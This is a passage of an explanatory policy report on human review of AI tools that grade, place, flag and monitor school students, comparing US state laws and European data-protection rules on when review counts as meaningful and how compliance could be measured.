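# Human oversight of AI decisions about students: can a measurable rule be written and tested?

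## What is a human oversight rule, and which school decisions would it cover?

Schools use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to score essays, suggest courses, estimate which students may drop out, and look for cheating, threats and weapons. A human oversight rule requires a person to review, or be able to change, what such a tool decides or recommends about a student. This person, called the reviewer, may be a teacher, an administrator or a hired scorer. Oversight matters most for high-stakes decisions, those with a material effect on a student, such as a grade, a placement, promotion to the next year or a suspension. The rule does not cover students' own use of AI for their work.

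AI tools are common in schools. Government Technology reports that 85% of the 806 middle and high school teachers surveyed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, between June and August 2025 used AI. Much of that use doesn't involve decisions about students. Education Week (2025) reported survey results in which 69% named curriculum and content development among their uses and 45% named grading tools. Schools also have systems of their own. The California School Boards Association (CSBA) summary *Survey highlights need for parent engagement around tech-use in schools* reports that 55% of teachers in one survey said their school uses student data to predict academic risk, and 88% said it monitors what students do online.

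### The tools and the decisions they feed

| Tool | Output | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring | A mark for an essay or test answer | The teacher who enters the grade, or the body that runs the test |
| Course placement | A recommended course or level | A counsellor or placement committee |
| Early-warning system | A risk score for dropping out | Staff who arrange extra support |
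| Detector of AI-written work | An estimate of how likely it is that software wrote the text | The teacher, then whoever handles misconduct |
| Exam proctoring | A recording with time stamps for suspicious behaviour | An instructor or a hired proctor |
| Message monitoring | An alert about a student's message, search or file | The vendor's staff, then school administrators, sometimes police |
| Weapon detection | A camera image of a possible gun | The vendor's staff, then district safety staff, then police |

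Few of these outputs are themselves decisions. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, for example, uses test scores, attendance, demographics and other information to predict whether a student will drop out. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction expects the school to choose the response, which could be a programme to improve attendance if a high-risk student also has low attendance. Although the score doesn't directly deprive any student of anything, a student whose risk it underestimates may never get this help.

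Detectors of AI-written work pose a more obvious danger. An expert told Education Week (2024) that a false accusation can affect a student's standing or disciplinary record. The article also noted research suggesting that detectors more often misattribute English learners' writing to AI.

An oversight rule should cover safety alerts as well as grades and suspensions, because alerts can lead to arrest or involuntary hospitalisation even though they look less like decisions. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee who made an offensive joke in a school chat. Gaggle, a monitoring program, flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother said she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school system had not used the product as intended. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years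 led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation under a state mental health law.

It makes sense to attach the rule to the decision rather than the software, because the same scoring tool can comment on a first draft, where an error does little harm, or set a final grade.

### Four positions for a person

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation must assign someone to the job and train them for it. That person could work at any of several points in the decision process, and the choice greatly affects which problems they can catch.

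A school that uses AI to grade essays can involve a person in several ways. One teacher reads each essay, forms a view and consults the AI score as a second opinion. She decides with AI advice, and could carry on if the tool broke down. Another teacher approves each output, starting from the AI score and accepting or changing it before it goes into the gradebook. Both are cases of a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the AI output takes effect (Oklahoma has its own definition of the term). In a third school, the tool posts grades by itself while a head of department monitors a dashboard and can step in. She is "on the loop", and will notice only what the dashboard shows. Finally, a school can let the grades stand and have an assistant principal hear appeals. He sees only the grades that families notice and dispute, which will include few that are too high.

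Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe a similar scale for AI systems in general. It runs from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to acting directly. They warn that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective. They also argue that people who bear the consequences without having chosen or operated the system need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy. On that view, a school owes its students an appeal route in addition to review.

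One person can hold more than one of these positions. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles, so a teacher who grades with a tool may also be the only check on it. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of patterns across many outputs. A teacher who approves thirty grades one at a time is unlikely to see that the tool marks one group of students down slightly across the whole district, so someone has to review grades across the district to detect it.

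In practice the positions get mixed up, and a case from Baltimore County, Maryland, shows the danger. Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert, software that searches camera footage for objects resembling guns. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says that trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert, and that only validated alerts should go to the police. Principals and others receive the same alerts for awareness only. On October 20, 2025, the software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School at 7:04 p.m. Safety staff and a police representative reviewed the image and cancelled the alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, and police drew guns on the student, who had been holding a bag of chips.

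Five people from the school system and ten from the police received that alert, according to findings by Maryland's inspector general for education reported in The Baltimore Banner. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's own monitoring staff had also looked at the image before sending it on. A rule that "a person must review every alert" would therefore have been satisfied twice. The reviewers with the power to cancel the alert made the right decision, but the failure occurred because someone who was only supposed to be informed acted anyway. A rule therefore has to name whose review counts and prevent others from acting without it.

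### From a rule to a quantified rule

"A teacher must review AI grades" is an oversight rule, but it is very hard to check because "review" could mean anything from glancing down a list of thirty marks to reading the essays. A principal who wanted to show compliance could do little more than ask the teachers whether they had reviewed the grades.

A quantified oversight rule has three parts: the thing to count, the number to reach, and the test that shows whether the school reached it. One example is "two teachers must independently re-mark a random 10% of AI grades each term". The thing to count is AI grades that two teachers have marked afresh, and the number to reach is 10% of each term's AI grades. The test is only implied, though a careful drafter would spell it out: an auditor compares the list of all AI grades with the re-marking records. If the tool issued 3,000 grades in a term, the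 auditor should find 300 pieces of work with two new marks each.

The words "random" and "independently" matter as much as the 10%. Teachers who pick the work themselves may pick short or easy pieces, which would be a poor guide to the other 90%. Teachers who see the AI grade first may give a grade closer to it than they otherwise would. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led to a different answer. A random audit is a second, independent check of finished decisions chosen by chance.

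Even this rule fixes only coverage, the share of AI outputs that a person reviews, and sets no standard for what the review finds. A school could re-mark its 300 pieces, find that 90 of the AI grades were badly wrong, change nothing and still comply. A drafter who cared about results would have to measure something else, such as how often reviewers change an output (the override rate) or what share of the wrong outputs they correct (the detection rate).

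### Two kinds of error, and who decides what is an error

A tool that flags students can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on a student who should not have one, such as an honest writer whom a detector marks as a cheat. A false negative is a missing flag on a student who should have one. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. If a school lowers the score at which an early-warning system raises a flag, it will find more of the students who will drop out but also flag more who won't. *Of Needles and Haystacks*, a paper on the design of the Wisconsin system, notes that many dropout indicators balance the two errors poorly. The Wisconsin design uses the receiver-operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of real cases found against the share of other students wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off.

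Reviewers often see false positives, but they never see false negatives, because those produce no alert. Lurye found that Gaggle sent the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old schoolmate while an Omnilert weapons detection system was running. The cameras that ran the detection software had no view of the gun, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), so reviewers had no alert to validate or cancel.

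Some invented numbers show how large this blind spot can be. Suppose that 50 of a school's 500 students will drop out unless somebody helps them. An early-warning tool flags 60 students, but only 35 of them are among the 50, so it misses 15. A perfect reviewer who studies all 60 files will remove the 25 false alarms, but the 15 missed students, 30% of those who needed help, will still be among the 440 whom nobody reviewed. The school can find them only by checking unflagged students. A random tenth of the unflagged files, 44 in all, would contain one or two of the 15 on average. That is few, but repeating the check over several years would find enough to estimate how many students the tool misses.

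Counting errors requires a reference judgement, the answer against which the district checks both the tool and the reviewer. For an essay, it might be the mark agreed by two experienced teachers who did not see the AI's mark. The choice of reference can greatly change the result. Maryland's inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that went on to Baltimore County's schools required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts and fewer than four police calls. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, four students cite the inspector general for the claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this does not follow, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Nearly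 every alert was wrong if the reference is whether there was a reason to call the police, but a smaller, unknown share was wrong if the reference is whether there was something a guard should look at.

The Lawrence figure has a different weakness. The officials who handled the alerts also classed them as non-issues, so the figure cannot show how often they were mistaken. Dropout predictions are even harder to check, because the outcome is not known for years and a student who was flagged, got help and graduated looks like a false positive in the data.

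### An example: 1,000 maths placements

Course placement avoids some of these difficulties, so the rest of this report uses it as the working example, set in an invented district. Each year 1,000 students enter the district's ninth grade. An AI tool recommends a maths course for each of them, and a counsellor approves or changes every recommendation before it takes effect. The counsellor is the reviewer and a human in the loop, and coverage is 100%.

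The tool can recommend a course that is too hard, so the student struggles or fails, or one that is too easy, which may put advanced maths out of reach in later grades. Because the counsellor handles all 1,000 recommendations, she has a chance to catch both kinds of error. If the district tried to save time by sending her only the students recommended for the advanced course, she could still stop a placement that was too hard, but she would never see a capable student whom the tool had recommended for the lower course.

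For a reference judgement, the district could ask two experienced maths teachers to study a student's record and agree on a course, without seeing the tool's recommendation or the counsellor's choice. Doing this for all 1,000 students would mean repeating every placement by hand, so the district would have to use a sample. Without these reference judgements, the district has only the approval log, and a log with 1,000 approvals and no changes could come from a perfect tool or from a counsellor who clicked "approve" every time without reading.

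## What do school AI laws require, and could anyone check compliance?

Since July 1, 2026, the *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (Senate Bill 1734) has required the state's public schools to review what an AI tool produces before they use it. The act is unusual because it puts the duty of human review in the statute itself. By June 10, the think tank FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed 71 bills on AI in classroom instruction in 27 states, of which 11 had become law. Most of the enacted laws it describes add AI to the curriculum or direct agencies and districts to write policies.

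### Oklahoma's act, clause by clause

The act defines "human-in-the-loop" to mean that an educator or authorised school employee "maintains oversight, review, and final decision-making authority" over AI outputs. This is looser than the usual sense of the term, because a counsellor can hold final authority over 1,000 maths placements without opening any of them. A separate clause mostly prevents this by requiring an educator or authorised employee to review outputs "prior to use in instruction, feedback, assessment, or decision-making".

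That clause has no exceptions and no mention of sampling, so it implies that every output a school uses must be reviewed. In the invented district, 1,000 recommendations need 1,000 reviews. An inspector could check this from a list that gives, for each recommendation, the reviewer's name, the time of the review and the time the placement took effect. A missing name or a review that came after the placement would be a breach. But the act doesn't require districts to keep such a list, so an inspector might not be able to tell from a district's files whether it reviewed every recommendation or none.

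Even a perfect list would show little about how well the outputs were reviewed. A counsellor could get through all 1,000 recommendations in under three hours at ten seconds each, or in about 167 hours, roughly four working weeks, at ten minutes each. Either would count as review, because the act sets no minimum time. It also sets no limit on how many outputs one person may handle and no share of errors that the reviewer must catch. It requires only that the reviewer be an educator or an authorised employee, so a district could apparently authorise an office clerk to check maths placements.

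The act's reach beyond the classroom is also unclear. It defines a "classroom AI tool" as one that supports instruction, learning activities, assessment or educators' workflows. An essay scorer clearly fits this definition, but software that scans messages or camera footage fits poorly. The review clause might still cover a safety alert, because it refers to AI outputs used in "decision-making" generally. It is unclear whether a call to the police counts as a "high-stakes educational decision".

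Parents receive a written disclosure each year that lists the AI tools, their vendors, the student data involved and the purpose of each tool. It need not mention who reviews the outputs or how often reviewers change them. Districts have until the start of the 2027–28 school year, a year after the duty to review began, to adopt a policy that names the people responsible for approving and overseeing tools. The act sets no penalty and provides for no inspector. The State Board of Education can make rules to implement the act, and could perhaps add a numerical requirement that way.

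### A chatbot that answers live

The review clause expressly covers student-facing tools, and many of these are chatbots. If 25 students each send a chatbot one message every two minutes, it will produce 750 replies an hour. A teacher who had to approve each reply before the student saw it would have less than five seconds for each one and no time to teach.

Legislators can hardly have wanted this, because the same act lets parents opt their children out of student-facing tools and requires such tools to suit students' ages, which makes sense only if students are going to use them. Schools therefore need a narrower reading. A teacher could test the chatbot before the lesson and approve it as a whole, but her students would get different replies from the ones she reviewed. She could read the transcripts afterwards and might catch errors, but that wouldn't be review "prior to use". She could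 also take the clause to apply only when she uses a transcript to set a grade or choose a course. That reading is the most workable, although it ignores the words "instruction" and "feedback".

The state education department has taken roughly this approach. The State of Oklahoma's *Guidance and Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence in Oklahoma K-12 Schools* (2026), issued in July, calls for a human in the loop "at key decision points" and forbids AI outputs from automatically determining outcomes for students. It doesn't define a key decision point, so the review requirement shrinks from every output to those a district considers key. But the guidance also says teachers should always review AI-generated instructional materials before they reach students. This brings the problem back, since a chatbot's explanation of fractions is arguably instructional material. An inspector could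 cite one passage to excuse an unreviewed reply and another to fault it. Guidance also doesn't amend a statute, so a district that reviews only at key decision points takes some legal risk.

CBS News' *Florida Board of Education passes AI rules for K-12 schools* reports that students in Florida will not be able to use AI unsupervised, and that staff must be able to suspend or disable a product immediately without the vendor's help. Districts must finalise their policies by July 1, 2027. An inspector could test the shut-off requirement by timing how long a teacher takes to switch off the chatbot.

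### The "primary basis" test

Oklahoma's act also forbids schools from using AI tools as the "primary basis" for grading, discipline, placement, promotion, retention or other high-stakes educational decisions. The act does not define "primary basis", and whether the counsellor in the invented district is breaking the law depends on what the phrase means.

Under the most lenient reading, AI is not the "primary basis" for a decision as long as a person makes the final decision. The State of Oklahoma gives as an example of compliant practice a tool that gathers evidence or drafts an initial assessment, as long as a qualified person makes the final determination. Under this reading, the counsellor may approve all 1,000 recommendations, and an inspector needs only her signature to confirm compliance. But the ban would then add nothing to the act, which already requires a person to review outputs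 and hold final authority over them.

It seems more natural to ask what the decision is based on. Some districts might use a formula that gives, say, 40% of the weight to the AI score, 30% to last year's maths grade and 30% to a teacher's recommendation. The AI score then has the largest weight, but less than the other two combined. Legislators could decide whether to allow this by setting a maximum weight for the AI score, and an inspector could check the formula. But if a counsellor weighs the evidence in her head, the inspector has no weights to check.

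A district could find out what she would have decided without the tool by giving her a random sample of files with the recommendation hidden. Suppose her choices match the hidden recommendations in 80% of these files, but she follows 99% of the recommendations she can see. Across 1,000 placements, this would suggest that seeing the recommendation changed her choice for about 190 students. Some of those changes might have corrected her own mistakes.

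This experiment describes a reviewer's habits, but Oklahoma's ban applies to each decision. A parent who disputed one placement would need notes showing what else the counsellor had considered for that student, and the act doesn't require the counsellor to write any.

The state advises districts not to make detectors of AI-written work the "sole basis" for disciplinary action, which is a weaker limit than the statute's. A teacher who sees a high detector score and then glances at the essay is no longer relying on the score alone, but the score may well remain her primary basis.

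### What the guidance adds about records

The guidance describes "review protocols" and "override mechanisms" as legally required. Neither term appears in the act, so the department is presumably explaining what review and final authority involve. An inspector could ask for the written procedure and watch a teacher override an output, but this wouldn't show whether she ever does so outside the inspection.

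The department also tells districts to verify, before adopting a tool, that they can configure it so it cannot issue grades, disciplinary actions or placements by itself. It suggests questions for vendors, including whether the tool can hold back every outcome until an educator has reviewed and manually confirmed it, and how a teacher can override a recommendation immediately. Another suggested question is whether the tool keeps a continuous, unalterable audit trail that logs AI outputs against the outcomes people confirmed.

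The audit trail would be the most useful of these for enforcement. An inspector could use one for the 1,000 placements to calculate coverage and the override rate in a few minutes. If it also recorded when the counsellor opened each file, the inspector could find runs of approvals made seconds apart. It wouldn't show which recommendations were wrong. Because the question is optional, a district can buy a tool without an audit trail and still follow the guidance.

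The department's three risk levels are less helpful because they depend on the data a tool collects. The lowest level includes tools that need no personally identifiable information, so a program that scores anonymised essays could count as low risk even if its scores decided who passed the year.

### Bills in other states

Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, sorts US human-in-the-loop provisions from many sectors into four groups. Simple review provisions require some human involvement, and Khan warns that even a cursory look can become a way to avoid the rules. "Worker-in-command" provisions let the worker reject, modify or override the output. A third group gives more weight to the worker's own evaluation, for instance by requiring independent evidence. The fourth reserves particular tasks for people. Oklahoma's act combines simple review with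 final human authority, and its ban on AI as a primary basis encourages independent evaluation.

Six other texts show how the wording could differ, though none of them is law. Washington's bill came closest to becoming law. The state Senate passed the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5956* (2026), on AI and school discipline, by 35 votes to 13 on February 10 (Washington State Legislature, *Senate Bill Report SSB 5956*, 2026), but it returned to the Senate Rules Committee on March 12 (LegiList, *SB 5956*, 2026). The Utah Legislature's *Educational Technology Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), or SB 322, would have let schools volunteer for supervised AI trials, but it is listed as failed on March 6 (LegiScan, *UT SB0322*, 2026).

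The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 5253* (2026) went to a House committee on February 24, and LegiPlex's *House Bill H5253* (2026) shows no later step. The West Virginia Legislature's *House Bill 5205* (2026) would have the state board write a model AI policy for county boards of education. BillTrack50 (2026) lists its last action as a committee referral on February 5. The New York State Assembly's *Human-led instruction and artificial intelligence in schools* (2026), bill A11662, went to committee only on July 31. ExcelinEd's *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026) is a model policy from an education policy group, and states don't have to adopt it.

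Khan discusses only the Washington bill among these, but most of the others fit the scheme.

| Text | Closest group | Main requirement | Record that would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina General Assembly, H. 5253 | Simple review; protected tasks | "Meaningful human review" of automated discipline and placement; AI may not replace a teacher in assigning final grades | Evidence of what the reviewer read and did, plus an agreed meaning of "meaningful" |
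| West Virginia Legislature, HB 5205 | Simple review | Educators may not use generative AI to "independently" grade or issue high-stakes determinations | Any sign of whether a teacher took part |
| Utah Legislature, SB 322 | Worker in command | A licensed educator documents review and approval before a decision counts | A dated approval for each decision |
| Washington State Legislature, SSB 5956 | Independent evaluation | AI may not be the "sole or determinative basis" for discipline | A case file with evidence other than the AI output |
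| New York State Assembly, A11662 | Protected tasks | AI may not be the "primary instructor"; a certified educator directly supervises it | Timetables and staffing records |
| ExcelinEd model policy | None | Vendors keep chat records and monitor errors | The vendor's logs and annual summaries |

Utah's bill would have created the clearest records for checking compliance. It covered AI outputs that materially influence grades, placement, discipline, eligibility for programmes or academic records. An inspector could have checked each reviewer's licence and compared the number of such decisions with the number of approvals. A single missing approval would have been a breach.

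However, a log of names can lead people to blame the wrong party. Khan cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for how workers end up bearing responsibility for a system's failures. Oklahoma's act keeps responsibility for AI-informed decisions with school employees. An audit trail would show which counsellor approved a bad placement, but not whether the district had given her enough time to notice the problem. Khan mentions an earlier version of a California bill on critical infrastructure that would have barred performance metrics that may push workers into accepting a model's recommendations. None of the school texts in the table has a similar clause in its rules on review.

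A more ambitious bill in Washington addressed the evidence behind a decision. It would have stopped schools from suspending a student, or referring one to the police, solely on surveillance data "without independent human investigation and consideration of context". In the bill's text, this duty to investigate applies to surveillance data, although Khan describes it as applying to algorithmic predictions and scores. The bill simply bans relying solely on those. A school with a risk score and one other piece of evidence might therefore have avoided that ban, but it would still have had to show that the score was not "determinative".

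The bill didn't define "independent human investigation". A House committee amendment, published as the Washington State Legislature's *SSB 5956* (2026), would have defined it as a good-faith review by an authorised employee or contractor who examines the surveillance data, assesses its accuracy and reliability, and documents the investigation and the basis for the decision. An inspector could use that document to check compliance. In Baltimore County, a principal reported a weapons alert eleven minutes after safety staff had cancelled it. Such a document would have shown that staff had found no threat before the principal reported it.

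The definition is weaker on independence, because an investigator could satisfy it by looking only at the data the software had used. The amendment's summary includes a duty to exercise independent judgement without deferring to the output, but the operative text omits it. The amendment, which the House did not consider, would also have required a report by October 2027 on whether the human review requirements were adequate and effective.

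California has since enacted a stricter version for employees. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that, from July 2027, a person who disciplines or fires a worker with the help of an automated system must supply corroborating evidence and cannot merely approve the system's decision. Under a school version, an inspector could fairly easily check whether a file contains evidence from outside the software, but would find it harder to establish whether the reviewer had considered it.

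The South Carolina and West Virginia bills would give an inspector much less to check. South Carolina's would let parents sue for damages or an injunction, so a judge might decide what "meaningful" review is. West Virginia's restriction covers only generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images, so it probably wouldn't cover a conventional dropout-risk model. Where it does apply, a teacher who clicks "accept" on a grade the tool suggested could argue that the tool had not graded "independently".

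New York's bill would forbid schools to keep students' conversations with an AI system after the instructional session ends. This would protect privacy but destroy the evidence of what a chatbot told a student and whether a teacher stepped in. ExcelinEd instead requires vendors to keep auditable records of all student interactions with a chatbot, open to school staff and, on request, to parents. A state that wants to inspect human review has to decide how long to keep such records and who may see them.

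### Where the numbers are

As of October 7, 2026, no known US school bill or state school policy specifies a percentage of AI outputs to review, a minimum review time or a maximum workload per reviewer. FutureEd describes none, and neither does MultiState (2026), whose broader count in March found 134 bills on AI in education in 31 states. The closest example is an operating practice in Texas, which sends 25% of computer-scored test answers to human scorers.

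Lawmakers are willing to set numbers for other duties. Utah's bill gave the state board 24 hours to notify schools and vendors of a potential violation and usually gave them five business days to respond. West Virginia's bill would have county boards review their AI policies at least every two years. ExcelinEd's model gives vendors 72 hours to report a serious safety or privacy incident. Such deadlines are easy to set, and an inspector needs only two dates to check them. But to choose a sensible number for human review, a legislator would have to know how often the tool is wrong and how many of its errors a reviewer can be expected to catch.

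There may also be little pressure to try. *US states set new limits on AI use in classrooms* (Miller, 2026) reports that the new state measures have met little formal opposition from industry. A duty nobody can check is easy to accept, although Miller doesn't offer that explanation.

ExcelinEd's model policy comes closest to measuring errors. It requires vendors to define metrics for accuracy, bias and error rates, and to give districts an annual summary of the results and any corrective action. But it excludes student monitoring systems and most assessment platforms, so it does not cover many of the tools used in high-stakes decisions. It also sets no maximum error rate. A vendor could report that 20% of its tool's outputs were wrong, describe its corrective action, and still satisfy the clause.

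## When does human involvement count as meaningful in general law?

Oklahoma's act does not define how much a reviewer must do for a decision to count as the reviewer's rather than the tool's. European data protection regulators have worked on this question for years, because their law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. That law covers organisations that use personal data to make important decisions about people, including schools, though it was not written with maths placements in mind.

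### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, add that such decisions "should not concern a child".

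According to regulators, a decision can be "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a person was involved. Otherwise, a school could escape the article by paying a clerk to click "approve". In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, summarised the position in its own and European guidance. Reviewers must have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, must weigh it against other factors, and should not apply it routinely. The Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes a further warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

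A reviewer who routinely agrees with a tool may still be assessing each case, since a very good tool would rarely need correcting. But under the ICO's warning, the counsellor in the invented district would need evidence beyond her approval log that she had assessed the placements.

### A score that nearly always decides

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned a woman down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

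In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, is too low. The score therefore played "a determining role", even though the bank made the final decision. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

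A company that sells dropout-risk scores to schools could be in SCHUFA's position if schools nearly always act on the scores. The judgment's implications are less clear for a district that runs its own placement tool, because the CJEU tied its ruling to a situation with three parties, and a district that both calculates the recommendation and makes the placement can't pass responsibility to anyone else. A student's lawyer would argue that a recommendation can play a determining role no matter who calculates it.

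The judgment doesn't specify how often a decision-maker has to follow a score before the score's role becomes "determining". The judges relied on the German court's description of lenders who draw "strongly" on the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

A district could still count how often its reviewers follow the tool, but should look separately at the recommendations that could harm a student, just as the German court looked at what happened after a low score. Suppose the tool recommends the lower maths course for 300 of 1,000 students and the advanced course for the other 700. The counsellor moves three of the 300 up and 97 of the 700 down. She has overridden 10% of all recommendations, which looks fairly independent, but she has followed 99% of those that keep students out of advanced maths.

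The largest recent penalty under Article 22 concerned a simpler failure, the lack of any human involvement. The French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over automated decisions about its drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings without a person being involved, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία* (in Greek) reports that Uber plans to appeal and denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. Biçer's *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (2026) reports that the company also said people are now involved in such decisions. The fine shows that leaving people out can be very expensive, but a district can't infer from it whether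 ten seconds of a counsellor's time would be enough.

### The UK's test

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules date from February 5, 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

Under the new rules, a UK school has more freedom to let software make a significant decision alone. It may generally do so if it offers certain safeguards: it must inform the student and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data. A school that offers the safeguards has therefore not necessarily broken the law if its reviewers do too little for their involvement to count as meaningful. But a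 school that wrongly believes its review is meaningful may offer no safeguards.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance updated on March 31, names awarding grades and personalised learning among the matters where a decision may have a significant effect. ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.) To be meaningfully involved, a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
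- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Reviewers should apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because the decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. In effect, a school that wants all its decisions to count as human ones must review every one of them. If teachers re-marked a random 10% of 3,000 AI grades, they might measure the tool's errors very well, but the other 2,700 grades would still legally count as solely automated.

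The ICO's guidance recommends recording how the person was involved, but sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. In one of its examples, an HR manager reviews data from an automated clocking-in system and then decides to warn an employee about lateness. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but doesn't say how long the manager spent on the case or how many other warnings they issued at the same time.

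All this could still change. The consultation closed on May 29, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to publish final guidance in the summer. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice, which courts must take into account. The code was unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to the same article, and in November Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described it as forthcoming.

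The 2025 act also lets a UK minister make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that define cases in which human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. These regulations could set a numerical threshold. They could also say, for example, that an approval doesn't count if the reviewer never opened the student's file.

The same act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A counsellor who clicked "approve" 1,000 times without reading would fail the ICO's test but pass this one, because she had the opportunity to reject each decision.

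It is hard to know how many organisations would pass. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check its outputs, while 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and respondents could have interpreted "significant" differently.

### The 2020 exam grades

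An earlier dispute shows how an organisation can cite plenty of human work and still leave people little control over the result. In 2020 the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that most university applicants in England take at 18, because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a proposed grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, applied a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's past results. In larger subject groups, the model used the teachers' rankings but ignored their proposed grades.

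Almost 40% of the grades published on August 13 were lower than teachers had proposed. After protests, Ofqual replaced the model's lower grades with the teachers' grades four days later.

Ofqual maintained that applying the model was not automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board officers were involved in decisions on the grades. Thousands of teachers had taken part, but only before the calculation. The ICO's current draft would give that work little weight, because it treats a process as automated if a person only supplies the data and the system then makes the decision. The review also has to happen while the reviewer can still change the outcome, and teachers had no power to change a grade that the model had lowered. Exam board officers might have had that power, but they would have needed to assess around 700,000 individual grades.

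The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a diploma taught in many countries, had a similar problem that summer. Its examiners marked coursework, teachers predicted grades, and a formula combined these with data about each school's record. Norway's data protection authority gave notice that it intended to order the IB to correct the grades, which it considered unfair and inaccurate. The GDPR requires fairness and accuracy whether or not a person made the decision, so this argument did not depend on how much the examiners and teachers had contributed. A student with a wrong grade may find it easier to show that the grade is inaccurate than that a reviewer wasn't paying attention.

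### The reviewer's working conditions and knowledge

The Dutch authority that fined Uber published draft guidance on meaningful human intervention for consultation in March 2025. Its questions are grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance, so they concern the employer as well as the reviewer. A counsellor may have full authority to reject a recommendation but too little time to find out whether she should, or software that makes rejection much slower than approval. Under the guidance, organisations should consider such conditions, but it does not set a number of minutes per case.

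California's regulations on automated decision-making technology set three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these is missing, the business has extra duties, including notifying people before it uses the technology. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

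In education, these rules cover only admission to academic programmes, credentials such as diplomas, and suspension and expulsion. An ordinary essay mark appears to fall outside them, and a ninth-grade maths placement would count only if an advanced course is an academic programme to which the school admits students. The rules also bind only businesses above certain thresholds, so a large for-profit college might have to comply but a public school district would not.

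### The EU AI Act and its two-person rule

Article 22 applies to individual decisions, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems. The Act sets separate duties for the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. For a school, the provider is usually the vendor. Tuomi explains in *Regulating artificial intelligence in the education domain* that the European Commission saw education as a possible high-risk area because AI can influence people's access to education and their later opportunities.

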